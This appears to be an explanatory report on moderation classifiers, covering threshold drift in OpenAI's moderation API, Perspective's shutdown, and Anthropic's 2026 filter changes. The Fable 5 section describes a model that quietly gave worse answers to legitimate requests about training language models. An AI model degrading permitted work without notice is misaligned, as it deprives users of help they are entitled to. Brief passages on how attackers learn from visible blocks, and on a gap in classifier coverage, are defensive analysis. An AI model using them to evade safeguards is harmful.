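Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. A customer could run a replacement on some of these texts and look for the threshold at which it flags about the same share as Perspective. The two would still disagree on individual texts, so the customer should also read a sample of the disagreements.

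OpenAI tried to make thresholds last longer. In 2024 it announced that its new model's scores were calibrated to represent the probability that a text breaks the policy, so about 70% of texts scoring 0.7 should be violations. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, a post on its developer forum, OpenAI told customers that old thresholds "should work very similarly" on future models. Its current guide gives a weaker assurance, since it includes a warning about recalibration.

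Calibration can't keep individual verdicts stable. One version could score a text 0.4 and the next 0.8, even if both are well calibrated on average. Calibration also depends on the texts used to check it, and a gaming forum or a medical service may receive very different texts. A fixed threshold in a customer's code, such as the 0.5 cut-off for violence in an example from NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, can therefore have a different effect after every update.

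The switch to the 2024 model caused trouble for at least one customer that had set its own thresholds. In the OpenAI forum post *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*, adharbertwork reported that the old model had flagged about ten items a day out of a few thousand, while the new one flagged about 1,000. Raising the thresholds didn't solve the problem. This is a single complaint without labeled data, so some of the new flags may have been correct. The customer was testing the new model deliberately. If an alias had switched to the new model without notice, the first sign would have been a hundredfold increase in flags.

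Better average performance doesn't rule out such problems. OpenAI tested its 2024 model in 40 languages and found improvement in 98% of them, so about one language did not improve.

Customers can detect silent changes by sending the service the same few hundred texts every day and comparing the scores. A hosted classifier should give the same text nearly the same score each time, so if many scores shift on one day, the provider has probably changed something. The customer can then recheck the thresholds before complaints arrive. The texts should include some that score close to the thresholds, where a small shift changes the verdict.

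### Anthropic's filters in 2026

Anthropic has described its classifier updates in more detail than most providers, including some that went wrong. The first update it described for 2026 involved a filter that users weren't supposed to notice.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, the service quietly gave worse answers to people who asked for help with training frontier language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports critics' objections that researchers could no longer benchmark the model reliably and that users couldn't trust a model that became less capable without notice. On the evening after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would instead openly send such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A spokesperson also warned that there might be more false positives.

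Security is a reason to hide filters, because attackers can learn from a visible block which prompts to reword, as in Anthropic's test of live blocking with self-assessment. But if a filter is hidden, a user who gets a poor answer because of a false positive can't know there is anything to appeal, so the operator loses one of the few ways to learn about wrong blocks.

The next update was the classifier released on July 1, after the export controls. Its reported success rate of over 99% covers only the technique found by Amazon's researchers. Anthropic didn't give the number of prompts it tested, the previous classifier's result on the same prompts, or the share of other jailbreaks that the new version missed. It also didn't say how much more often the new version flagged harmless coding requests.

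Outside testing doesn't show that the update made the model safer. The government researchers who called the safeguards "extraordinarily strong" had tested both the old and the new ones, and Anthropic's announcement uses that phrase for both. Anthropic has since promised to share new safeguards with the government for independent testing after significant jailbreaks, which could produce a proper comparison if the government publishes the results.

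When Anthropic loosened its biology classifier in August, it gave a figure for the drop in diverted requests but not for the dangerous requests the classifier missed. It wrote only that it had checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Readers therefore can't tell whether the new version misses dangerous requests as often as the old one or slightly more often. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

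The same month, a risk report disclosed that contractor traffic had run without biological-weapon classifiers for 11 months. According to The Next Web, outside vendors had vetted the contractors, many of these vendors had screening too weak to stop a malicious applicant, and most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic acknowledged that a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April 2026.

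A simple alarm for too few flags could have revealed the gap early. The 133 million exchanges averaged about 400,000 a day. At the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's production system, they would have produced roughly 200 flags a day, but the platforms recorded none. Contractors' conversations differ from ordinary traffic, and the classifiers changed during those months, so 200 is only a rough guide. Even at a hundredth of that rate, though, a month without a flag would have been very suspicious. Operators should therefore set alarms on every route for too few flags as well as too many.

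Anthropic's later search of the transcripts is useful evidence, but it can't fully replace the missing checks. A search after the fact can't block anything, and this one relied on Claude Sonnet 5 to recognize disguised requests.

In June Anthropic released Fable 5 with very broad filters rather than hold it back, but in November it responded to weak filters by delaying new models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, titled *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require."

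Press coverage partly confused the pause in releases with another delay announced in the same essay. Johnson connects the pause with a six-week period for building new protections, but Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the six weeks apply to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model, which the company postponed mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment. The pause in releases depends on the classifiers and has no stated end date. In the quoted passage, Amodei doesn't name the models, the kinds of misuse or the test that the classifiers failed.

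| Event in 2026 | What Anthropic measured | What it stated without a figure |
|---|---|---|
| Visible filters, June | No published result | Users may see more false positives |
| New cybersecurity classifier, July | Blocks one technique in over 99% of cases | Flags harmless coding requests more often |
| New biology classifier, August | Diverts about 85% fewer biology requests | Still generally catches dangerous ones |
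| Contractor gap, disclosed in August | 133 million exchanges without the classifiers, 1,197 transcripts marked high risk | Vendors might have hired a threat actor |
| Pause in releases, November | No published result | Classifiers fall short of the standard for more capable models |

### What providers don't publish

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a miss rate for each version and each kind of harm. OpenAI comes closest with the data sheet for its 2024 snapshot, which gives the area under the precision-recall curve for 13 categories. This area summarizes precision over all thresholds, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The scores range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, with 0.747 for advice on wrongdoing.

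These scores show which categories are hard for the model, but not how many harmful texts it misses. That number depends on the threshold, and a user in the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values* notes that OpenAI doesn't disclose the scores at which its model flags text. The tests used only datasets available in September 2024, so they can't show how well the model handles attacks that appeared later.

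Providers have a legitimate reason to keep some details secret. Attackers could use a table of miss rates by category to find where a classifier is weakest, and exact thresholds to work out how far they have to lower a prompt's score. This reason is stronger for classifiers that screen for biological weapons content than for those that screen for insults in a comment section. It doesn't apply to much of what customers need, such as a dated log of changes, the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, the number of prompts used to calculate a percentage, or a notice that the provider has rolled back an update.

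Providers could share the more sensitive figures privately with large customers or government testers. For an update, the most useful figures would be the miss rates of the old and new versions on the same attacks, at the thresholds in use, and the number of negative flips. Until providers share these figures, customers have to estimate the rates by labeling a sample of their own traffic and running it through each new version before they switch. They can do this only if the provider lets them keep using the old version in the meantime.
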